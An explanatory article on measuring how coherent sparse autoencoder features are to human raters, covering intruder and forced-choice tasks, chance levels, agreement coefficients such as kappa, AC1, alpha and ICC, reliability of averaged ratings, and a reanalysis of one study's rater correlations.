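# Rater reliability, expertise and statistical power in human studies of neural network features

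## What does a human test of a network's features measure?

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a direction, neuron or dictionary element that is active on some inputs and that researchers take to stand for a concept. One feature of a language model might be active on units of measurement, and one feature of a vision model on photographs containing stripes. For each input, every layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, one per neuron. Interpreting these one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

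They turned instead to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Written out, the activations x for one input become

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is the fixed direction that belongs to one feature, each f is the strength with which that feature is active on this input, and b is a constant offset. Training has two aims: the sum should come close to x, and almost all of the f's should be zero. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Nothing in the training refers to people or to concepts, so whether the features make sense to anyone is a separate question, and somebody has to look.

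Researchers have since proposed many SAE variants. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the K strongest features for each input, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Each variant is a method, meaning a procedure that produces features or explanations of them. Researchers want to know which method produces the most coherent features. A feature is coherent to the extent that people see something in common among the inputs that activate it.

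Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish whether a feature is coherent from whether anyone can describe it and whether the description predicts anything, and they complain that researchers routinely conflate these questions. A rater may see at once that four snippets belong together and still struggle to say what they have in common. Coherence also does not show that the network uses the feature. Testing that requires intervening on the network. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, instead build human judgment into the definition, so that a direction counts as a feature when people can discern what it responds to. The wider usage, which allows for incoherent features, has the advantage that a feature can fail a test of coherence.

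### Three tasks and their chance levels

In an intruder test, a rater sees several inputs that activate a feature and one intruder that does not, and must pick out the intruder. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses five snippets of text. For a feature that is active on units of measurement, four of them might read "2000 kg of steel were", "10 tons of wheat in", "2 g of sand" and "10 days since", and the intruder might read "The dog was walking in". The words on which the feature is active are highlighted, as are random words in the intruder so that it does not stand out. A rater who guesses is right 20% of the time.

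In a two-alternative forced choice, the rater must say which of two inputs activates the feature more strongly, and guessing is correct 50% of the time. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied this task from psychophysics to image networks in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, and then two new photographs. If the strong references all showed stripes and the weak ones plain surfaces, a participant would pick a photograph of a zebra over one of a lake. Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the references were natural photographs, and in 82% when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm optimises to activate the feature. Without references they were correct close to 50% of the time, so the two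 photographs alone did not reveal the answer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later gave the same task to crowdworkers, who are recruited and paid per task through an online platform, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses a variant. Subjects saw a cluster of images from one end of a feature's range, for example its strongest activations, and chose which of two further clusters came from the same end. One of the networks was untrained, which gives a more demanding baseline than chance because even a random filter can sort images by colour or brightness, and people can notice that.

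The third task is a rating scale. In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), raters saw summary information about a feature and inputs from the full range of its activations. They then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature is mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. A rater who saw a dozen passages in which the highlighting always fell on a percent sign would presumably answer "Yes" and write "percent signs" underneath. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated interpretability from 0 to 100, and random SAE features averaged 52.8.

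The figure of 52.8 is hard to interpret on its own. A rating scale has no chance level, because the network does not determine a right answer. A rater who never looks at the inputs can produce any average, and raters may use the scale differently, so that one person's 50 is another's 70. Only differences between conditions in the same study are very informative, and raters' expectations can influence even those. For that reason, the raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) saw features in random order and were not told which SAE each came from.

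Different chance levels also make studies harder to compare. Suppose a rater recognises the right answer in 60% of trials and guesses in the rest. This rater scores 68% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) on a five-option intruder test and 80% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50) on a two-alternative forced choice, a difference due entirely to guessing.

### Where the intruder test comes from

The intruder test is older than SAEs. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for topic models, statistical models that find recurring themes in a collection of documents and represent each theme, or topic, as a list of words with probabilities. Researchers had mostly judged these models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and had assumed that the topics meant something to people.

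In the word intrusion task, a subject saw six words in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, had a low probability in that topic but a high one in another topic of the same model, so that it would not stand out just for being rare. Most people readily remove "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". They choose more or less at random from "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", and a random choice finds the intruder one time in six, or about 17%.

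The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A job contained ten such tasks and paid between 7 and 15 cents, and eight workers did each job. The score of a topic, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of subjects who picked the true intruder:

model precision = (number of subjects who chose the intruder) / (number of subjects)

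With eight subjects, the score can only move in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Chang and colleagues scored three kinds of topic model this way, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best but scored worst with people, so measuring prediction could not replace testing with people.

The five most probable words of one topic in the study were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight subjects chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong. This counted as wrong because "taxis" was a genuine word of the topic, so the topic could score at most 12.5%. Subjects who had no idea would produce about the same score. You can't tell from the score alone that these subjects agreed almost perfectly, or that their choice was sensible, since the other four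 words belong together.

### What goes into one answer

The "taxis" topic would probably have scored better if only its first four words had been on the screen. An answer therefore depends on more than the coherence of the thing under test. Let y be 1 if a rater answers a trial correctly and 0 if not. Then, as a first approximation,

y = μ + M + F + T + R + e

Here μ is the average accuracy over the whole study, and M is the amount by which the method raises or lowers that average. F is the difference between this feature and the average for its method. T is the effect of the inputs shown in this trial, and R is the effect of the rater, who may be more or less accurate than most. The last term, e, is the remaining variation due to chance, including lucky guesses and accidental responses.

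Suppose the average accuracy is 67.5%. The method adds 2.5 points, an easy feature adds 15, a fairly obvious intruder adds 5, and the rater's tiredness subtracts 10, so the probability of a correct answer is 80%. The rater gives one answer, which is right or wrong, so e, the difference between the result and that probability, is either plus 20 points or minus 80. Either value is much larger than the 2.5 points that a comparison of methods is meant to detect.

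The sum is a simplification, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and the terms interact: a chemist will do better than other raters on a feature for chemical names but no better on a feature for French verbs. It still shows which sources of error shrink with more data. Averaging over many raters reduces R and e, but not T if all the raters saw the same trial, as the eight workers did with each set of six words. Eighty workers would have measured the difficulty of the "taxis" question very precisely, but their results would still have depended on "taxis" being on the list. Only new trials, with newly drawn inputs, can separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the particular inputs drawn.

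The maximum size of T depends on how researchers choose the inputs. Borowski and colleagues took their two photographs from the extremes of each feature's range because they wanted the best performance that people could reach. Accuracy also depended on the number of reference images. It was 73% with a single natural reference image, compared with 92% in their main experiment. Both figures are percentages of correct answers on a two-alternative forced choice, and neither is a definitive measure of the features' coherence.

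A rater can also pass a test by noticing a superficial property of the inputs. Jedryszek and Crook ran an intruder test on features of Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of proteins, with a language model as the judge instead of people. Each option was a stretch of protein with some amino acids highlighted. Over 5,640 trials the judge was right 34.3% of the time. A rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted, and not at their surroundings or function, was right 36.3% of the time. The judge may have recognised more than that, but it would have been hard to tell from these trials, and Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders that have the same highlighted amino acids as the other options. In a test with text, if the real examples all highlight a comma and the intruder highlights a noun, a rater can pass without any idea of what the sentences have in common.

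M may also depend on where the intruders come from. Chang and colleagues drew each intruder from another topic of the same model. They suspected that this hurt the correlated topic model, whose topics can be closely related, because an intruder from a neighbouring topic is harder to spot. Paulo and Belrose likewise draw intruders from inputs that activate other features of the SAE. Raters may therefore find intruders harder to spot in a dictionary full of near-duplicates than in one with well-separated features, and the first dictionary would get a lower score even if its features were individually just as coherent. Drawing the intruders for both dictionaries from one common pool would remove this difference.

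### Three claims that sound alike

Studies draw three kinds of conclusion from such answers, and often slide from one to the next.

The evidence that a particular feature is coherent is its score compared with chance, where the score is the share of correct answers over all judgments of that feature. This requires several judgments, preferably from several different trials, but no data on other features.

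The claim *this trained dictionary is more coherent than that one* compares averages over all the features in each of two particular SAEs. Nobody tests all of them, so the features in the study represent thousands of others, and the differences between features (F) become a source of error. Collecting many judgments of a handful of features would give precise estimates for those features but little information about the dictionary as a whole.

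*This method is more coherent than that one* is a claim about methods, each of which can produce any number of dictionaries. Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and a different seed gives a different SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. For the largest model they tried, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the much smaller GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run with an average probability of about 0.75. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary, and Paulo and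 Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose also required a match in both halves of the SAE, the encoder and the decoder, while Gerasimov and colleagues required one only in the decoder.

Two dictionaries could share almost no features and still be equally coherent on average, much as two random samples of voters can share no members and give the same poll result. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recur in nearly every run score higher on automatic interpretability tests than features that recur in almost none, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. A run that happens to find more of the recurring features could look better for that reason alone. Both teams scored their features with language models, so we don't yet know how much the average human score varies from seed to seed. Until we do, a comparison of one SAE per method cannot separate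 the effect of the method from the luck of the run, because M includes both.

*Jumping Ahead*, by contrast, collected only five ratings per SAE but covered 81 SAEs, 27 for each of three methods. These were spread over different layers, positions and sparsity levels of one language model. The paper concluded that people find the features of all three methods similarly interpretable. Sampling many SAEs is appropriate for comparing methods, but five ratings would be nearly useless for judging any one SAE.

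### A running example

The numbers in this hypothetical example are assumed, not measured. Researchers train two SAEs, A and B, by different methods on the same layer of the same language model. They compare them with a five-option intruder test, so chance accuracy is 20%. The true mean accuracy is 65% for A and 70% for B, where "true" means the accuracy that unlimited trials with unlimited raters on every feature in the dictionary would give. Within each SAE, the true per-feature accuracies have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

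The assumed standard deviation of 0.30 needs defending because it is large. If no feature can fall below the chance level, the standard deviation with a mean of 65% can be at most about 0.40, and only if every feature is either pure guesswork or perfect. The human scores in Paulo and Belrose's intruder study had a spread close to 0.30. Their mean was 64%, a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A bell curve with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.30 would put about 30% of features above 80% and 13% below 30%. Some of the observed spread must be noise from the limited number of trials per feature, so the true spread is probably a little smaller, but 0.30 seems a reasonable working figure.

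The 5-point difference between A and B is small compared with that spread. If we assume the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a random feature from dictionary B is more coherent than a random one from dictionary A only about 55% of the time.

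## How is agreement between raters calculated, and what does a value mean?

A study of features has perhaps five or ten answers per feature, from people who often disagree, and needs a measure of how much they disagree. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, cite a comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone. Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation are enough for most studies of features.

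### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, look at the same 20 features and answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if each feature responds to a single thing.

| | Ben: "Yes" | Ben: "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Yes" | 9 | 1 |
| Ana: "No" | 1 | 9 |

Percent agreement between two raters is the share of features on which they give the same answer. If they match on 18 of 20 features, agreement is 90%. With more than two raters, it is the share of pairs of raters who match. If three of four raters say "Yes" and the fourth says "No", three of the six possible pairs match, so agreement on that feature is 50%.

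Guessing also produces agreement. Two people who toss coins will match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement to expect if each rater kept their own share of "Yes" answers but handed them out without looking at the features. If Ana says "Yes" with probability p₁ and Ben with probability p₂, then

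e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Ana and Ben each said "Yes" ten times out of 20, so e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa works only for two fixed raters. Fleiss's kappa allows more, and the raters can differ from feature to feature as long as each feature has the same number of raters. The formula has the same form, but the chance agreement e is calculated from the pooled answers of all raters. If a share pₖ of all answers falls in category k, then e is the sum of the pₖ².

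The pooling matters when raters differ in strictness. Say Ana accepts 16 of 20 features and Ben only 8, all of them among Ana's 16. They agree on 12 features, or 60%. Cohen's e is 0.44, which gives a kappa of 0.29, while the pooled e is 0.52, which gives 0.17. Cohen's version is higher because it uses each rater's own acceptance rate, so the difference in strictness lowers e. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, since a systematic difference between raters is evidence that the data are unreliable and shouldn't improve the coefficient. The pooled version is also the natural choice for crowdworkers, since the raters change during the study.

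### When almost every answer is "Yes"

Now suppose Ana and Ben turn to a better dictionary, in which nearly all the features look coherent.

| | Ben: "Yes" | Ben: "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Yes" | 18 | 1 |
| Ana: "No" | 1 | 0 |

The raters still agree on 18 of 20 features, but each now says "Yes" 95% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. Kappa has fallen from 0.80 to slightly below 0, the value for chance agreement, even though the same raters still agree 90% of the time.

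The calculation is correct, and in a sense the result is too. Ben's answers help a lot in predicting Ana's in the first table but not at all in the second, because there the two "No" answers fell on different features. Kappa measures whether raters can tell the features apart, and the features here hardly differ. It therefore behaves more like a measure of reliability (the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between features) than like a measure of agreement in the everyday sense. It is also very unstable here. If Ben's single "No" had fallen on the same feature as Ana's, kappa would have been 1.

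A low kappa may mean that the raters were careless or that the features were all much alike, and you can't tell which from kappa alone. Adding raters doesn't help. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that every kappa-type measure has this problem.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, and 94% of the answers were "individuals". All three evaluators agreed on 84% of the trials, and 89% of pairs of answers matched, yet kappa was 0.042. Answers were more evenly split on whether a trial was of good or poor quality. For that question, 87% of pairs matched and kappa was 0.735.

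Zec and colleagues recommend a different coefficient, AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. For the two questions it came to 0.881 and 0.750, much closer to the raw agreement. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different allowance for chance. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a coin for the rest, so only the coin tosses can produce accidental agreement. Nobody knows how many items the raters guessed. Gwet estimates the share from the answers as 4p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "Yes". Half of those guesses will match by luck, so

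e = 2p(1 − p)

For Ana and Ben's first table, this gives a chance agreement of 0.50 and an AC1 of 0.80, the same value as kappa. For the second table, it gives a chance agreement of 0.095 and an AC1 of 0.89.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it rises as answers become more lopsided, when agreement is more likely by chance. In their example, two raters each say "Yes" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of the items. This is the lowest agreement possible with those shares, because they never both say "No". Yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Ana and Ben's second table has the same structure, with an AC1 of 0.89 even though they never picked out the same bad feature.

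The objection seems right when comparing dictionaries. Gwet's estimate treats an even split of answers as a sign of guessing, but raters who never guess would also give an even split if half the features in a dictionary were coherent. Still, AC1's supporters are right that a kappa of −0.05 can badly mislead readers into thinking that Ana and Ben usually disagreed.

A simpler remedy is to report agreement on "Yes" and "No" separately, as the share of each answer that the other rater matched. In the first table, both shares are 90%. In the second, the other rater matched 36 of 38 "Yes" answers (95%) and neither of the two "No" answers (0%). These two figures describe the second table better than any single coefficient.

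### Ordered answers and missing ones

Kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. If raters can answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", as in *Jumping Ahead*, a "Yes" against a "Maybe" ought to count for less than a "Yes" against a "No". Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by measuring disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. The researcher chooses how to score the disagreement between two ratings. For unordered categories, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numbers, the score is the squared difference, so if "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" are coded as 0, 1 and 2, a "No" and a "Yes" disagree four times as much as a "No" and a "Maybe". For ordered categories, the score depends on how many of the study's ratings lie between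 the two.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two observers each label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six items, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.40. Of the 20 answers, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, and two of these picked at random differ with probability 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095, so 60% agreement is barely better than chance in this example.

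Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. The calculation uses whatever pairs of ratings each item has and drops items with only one rating. This suits crowdsourced data, where some workers quit halfway and some features end up with more ratings than others. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items on a five-point scale, and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scale points are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers.

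The gap can be much wider. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers judge how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the scale was treated as ordered and 0.48 when the order was ignored. Most disagreements were only one step apart, and the unordered version counts those as heavily as larger ones. An alpha value is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the version it used.

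An agreement value calculated from forty items also has a margin of error. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated it by resampling their pairs of judgments 10,000 times, which gave a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* argues that the usual variance formula for Fleiss's kappa, which packages such as SPSS have adopted, is invalid for calculating such intervals. Researchers who use Fleiss's kappa should therefore check which method their software uses.

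For ratings on a numerical scale, such as the 0 to 100 scale in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It splits the variance of the ratings into σ²_F, which comes from real differences between features, and σ²_E, which comes from everything that makes two ratings of the same feature differ. For a single rater,

ICC(1,1) = σ²_F / (σ²_F + σ²_E)

This version of the ICC measures the reliability of a single rating. It allows each feature to have different raters, so differences in how strict they are count as noise. If the same people rate every feature, other versions can remove those differences.

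| Coefficient | Answers | Raters | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Any number, in pairs | Leave out the gaps |
| Cohen's kappa | Binary or unordered | Two, the same throughout | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Binary or unordered | Same number for each feature | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, including ordered | Any number | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical or binary | Two or more | Simplest without gaps |

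### The mean of several raters

All these coefficients describe how well one rater's answers match another's. A feature's score, however, is usually an average over several judgments, and an average is more reliable than its parts. If the errors of k raters are independent, averaging divides the error variance by k:

ICC(1,k) = σ²_F / (σ²_F + σ²_E/k)

Writing r for the single-rater reliability turns this into the Spearman-Brown formula:

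reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Raters | Single-rater reliability 0.2 | Single-rater reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

For the mean rating to reach a reliability of 0.8, a study needs four raters if r is 0.5 and 16 if r is 0.2. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) studied word meaning in *SCRIBE* by asking 921 participants how strongly a given property applies to a given concept, in three conditions that differed in the surrounding sentence. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.40, 0.27 and 0.24 in the three conditions, while the mean of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84, 0.74 and 0.72. Each pair of figures necessarily fits the formula because both come from the same variances, so the fit doesn't confirm that the errors were independent.

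In the running example the answers are right or wrong. The total variance of such an answer is P(1 − P), where P is the mean accuracy, so the reliability of one judgment is

r = σ²_F / (P(1 − P))

For SAE A, with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 0.30 between features, r is 0.09 / 0.2275, or about 0.40. The mean of five judgments then has a reliability of 0.77, and the mean of ten, 0.87. For binary answers, r is nearly equal to Fleiss's kappa, so it has the same base-rate problem. In an excellent dictionary, where raters found the intruder 90% of the time and the standard deviation between features was only 0.10, r would be 0.01 / 0.09, or 0.11. Those raters would seem far less reliable than SAE A's, even though they were more accurate.

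The calculation assumes that every judgment of a feature comes from a new rater and a new trial. If all the raters see the same trial, its particular difficulty is counted as a property of the feature, so the calculated reliability rises even though the feature is measured less accurately. Suppose the difficulty of individual trials varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 within a feature. Raters who share one trial per feature would then show a single-rater reliability of 0.49 instead of 0.40, and the Spearman-Brown formula would predict 0.91 for the average of ten raters. But only 73% of the variance in those averages would come from differences between features, and adding more raters could not raise that above 80%.

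### The noise ceiling

Researchers also want to know how well something else predicts the human scores, for instance a language model that plays the rater. Even a perfect predictor won't correlate perfectly with noisy scores. Let a feature's observed score be X = F + E, where F is its true value and E is error unrelated to F. A perfect predictor outputs F itself, and its correlation with the observed scores is

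cor(F, X) = cov(F, F + E) / (σ_F σ_X) = σ²_F / (σ_F σ_X) = σ_F / σ_X

Reliability is σ²_F / σ²_X, so the highest expected correlation between a predictor and the raters' scores, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of reliability. With five judgments per feature in the running example, the ceiling is √0.77, or 0.88. A second group of raters of the same size would correlate with the first at only 0.77, because its scores also contain errors. A predictor can therefore correlate more strongly with the first group's scores than the second group does, even if it uses no information that people lack.

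Researchers often estimate reliability this way. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, repeatedly split 25 people who had rated how authentic images looked into groups of 12 and 13. They correlated the groups' mean ratings, used Spearman-Brown to scale the result to all 25 raters, and then took the square root. They also allow for noise in the predictor, such as when a network gives different answers after retraining. The ceiling is then roughly the square root of the product of the human and predictor reliabilities.

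Dividing a correlation by the ceiling shows how much of the possible performance a predictor achieved. The language models in Kolling and colleagues' study correlated with human ratings at 0.64 to 0.73, against ceilings of 0.85 to 0.92, and so reached 75% to 81% of what was possible. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted how safe streets look to pedestrians, and their predictions correlated with 3,669 local ratings at 0.262. The ceiling was 0.737, so noise in the ratings explains only a small part of the shortfall. They add that studies in their field rarely report the reliability of their human ratings, and that without it readers can't tell a poor predictor from poor data.

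### When the task has a right answer

The coefficients come largely from fields such as content analysis and medicine, where raters supply the answer and their agreement is the main evidence that the answer is good. An intruder test has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the raters, so raters can agree and still be wrong. On the "taxis" topic in Chang and colleagues' study, at least 75% of the pairs of subjects agreed, yet at most one of the eight subjects was right. Re Depaolini and Hasson mention a similar result from research on artificial faces, where people may do no better than chance at telling real faces from fake ones but are consistent in their judgments as a group, presumably because they rely on the same misleading cues.

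Disagreement can also be the right outcome. If a feature is incoherent, nothing distinguishes the intruder, and the raters should scatter over the five options. Suppose a share p of raters find the intruder and the rest spread evenly over the other four options. Two raters then choose the same option with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/4

Agreement is 20% for a feature that leaves everyone guessing and 90% for one that raters judge with 95% accuracy. The raters may have been equally attentive in both cases. Low agreement on the first feature is a finding about the feature rather than a defect in the data.

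Discarding features with low agreement as "unreliable", a habit from other kinds of annotation that looks sensible, could inflate a dictionary's mean accuracy. Suppose 60% of the features have an accuracy of 95% and raters are guessing on the other 40%, giving a mean of 65%. Discarding the low-agreement features would raise the mean to 95%.

On a rating scale, raters who see an incoherent feature can all answer "No", so incoherence alone doesn't necessarily lower agreement. If half say "Yes" and half say "No", the feature may be borderline, or the raters may differ in how strictly they interpret the question.

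When answers are scored right or wrong, the ICC shows whether the study can distinguish better features from worse ones, but not whether any of them is coherent. If even perfect raters could only guess at the features in a dictionary, the ICC would be about zero. Kappa, alpha and the ICC are all undefined when everyone answers every question correctly, because each formula then divides zero by zero.

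### What the customary cut-offs rest on

Most readers will compare a kappa value with the labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents the original bands alongside a later version by Altman, which calls values below 0.20 "poor" instead of "slight".

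The labels also depend on the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) reports a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses of a personality disorder. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the labels to AC1 at all. Even with kappa alone, the labels can mislead, since Ana and Ben's 90% agreement was "substantial" in one table and "poor" in the other.

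Krippendorff's thresholds are slightly better justified. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from a text-analysis software company, summarises his advice as accepting an alpha of 0.800 in most cases and rejecting anything below 0.667, with stricter limits where lives are at stake. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in his 1980 textbook on content analysis that correlations between two variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the data is lower than that.

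The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb for one use of data, and nothing changes abruptly at that value. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40 if both variables have a reliability of 0.8, and 0.33 if both have 0.667. Whether 0.33 is still statistically significant depends on the number of items, which the threshold doesn't take into account. Reliability also differs between single ratings and their mean. Single ratings with a reliability of 0.2 fail every customary standard, but the mean of 30 of them has a reliability of 0.88. A comparison of two dictionaries needs accurate averages over many features, and these can be accurate even when the individual scores contain a good deal of random noise.

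Systematic error is more dangerous than random error, and a high coefficient doesn't rule it out. Reidsma and Carletta simulated data with known correct labels, corrupted the labels as a human annotator might, and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even from data with a very low kappa. When the simulated annotator overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so the network's measured accuracy was too high. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the true pattern was weak.

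The equivalent in a feature study would be raters who share a shortcut, such as calling a feature coherent if its highlighting always falls on punctuation. They would agree closely, and the SAE with more punctuation features would score higher. Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. In an intruder test, the wrong answers are a good place to start. If they scatter over the remaining options, the raters were probably guessing. If they pile up on one option, as they did on "taxis", something in the trial misled the raters.

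## How far do raters agree about the features of neural networks?

For SAE features, the most direct evidence comes from Paulo and Belrose, who acted as the raters in their own five-option intruder test. They averaged 64% accuracy on 105 features from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model, with 10 to 20 trials per feature. In each trial, the activating snippets all came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the average includes trials with weak activations as well as strong ones. Accuracy was 78% on the strongest tenth alone.

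Most of these scores seem to be based on one person's answers per feature. Paulo and Belrose compared two raters on a smaller set of 40 features, with only 3 to 5 trials per feature, and the raters' per-feature scores correlated at 0.87. The July 2025 version of their paper covered 56 features instead of 105 but reported the same correlation, so they apparently didn't repeat the comparison when they enlarged the study.

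A correlation across 40 features is not very precise. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.93. A correlation also doesn't measure whether one rater scores consistently higher than the other. If one rater scored every feature exactly 15 points lower than the other, the correlation would still be 1.

### Did both raters see the same trials?

Paulo and Belrose don't state whether the two raters answered the same trials. If the trials were different, the two sets of scores had only the features in common, and 0.87 estimates the reliability of a score based on 3 to 5 judgments. If the trials were the same, 0.87 overestimates that reliability, because the difficulty of particular snippets affected both sets of scores.

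The small number of trials provides some indirect evidence. If true accuracies have a mean of 64% and a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the running example, the reliability of one judgment is 0.09 / (0.64 × 0.36), or 0.39. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the expected correlation between two equally good raters who see different trials.

| Trials per feature and rater | Expected correlation |
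|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.76 |

The observed correlation of 0.87 is higher than all three. Even with five trials per feature, a correlation that high would occur by chance in only about one study in fifty. Larger differences between features could also produce it, but the standard deviation across features would have to be 0.36 with five trials per feature, or 0.40 with three. At 0.40, almost no features would be of middling difficulty, but about half the features in the main study scored between 30% and 80%.

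The correlation of 0.87 is easier to explain if both raters saw the same trials. With four shared trials per feature, it only requires that the raters were both right or both wrong on about 87% of the trials, which seems plausible for two people who designed the task together. But Paulo and Belrose describe picking the feature and the activation range at random for each trial, so that a rater would rarely see the same feature several times in a row. If they did this separately for each rater, the trials were different, and the 40 features were perhaps unusually clear-cut. Shared trials are the likelier explanation, though not a certain one, so 0.87 is weak evidence that four judgments are enough to score a feature.

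### Agreement with a language model

Paulo and Belrose also gave the test to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. On the 40 features, its scores correlated at 0.86 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.92) with one author's scores and at 0.69 (0.48 to 0.82) with the other's. Claude matched the first author about as closely as the two authors matched each other, and the second clearly less well. The difference between the correlations is probably real, even though their intervals overlap. Williams's test, which accounts for both correlations coming from the same features and for the similarity of the two authors' scores, gives t = 4.1 with 37 degrees of freedom, or p < 0.001. The p-value is approximate because scores from so few trials move in large steps.

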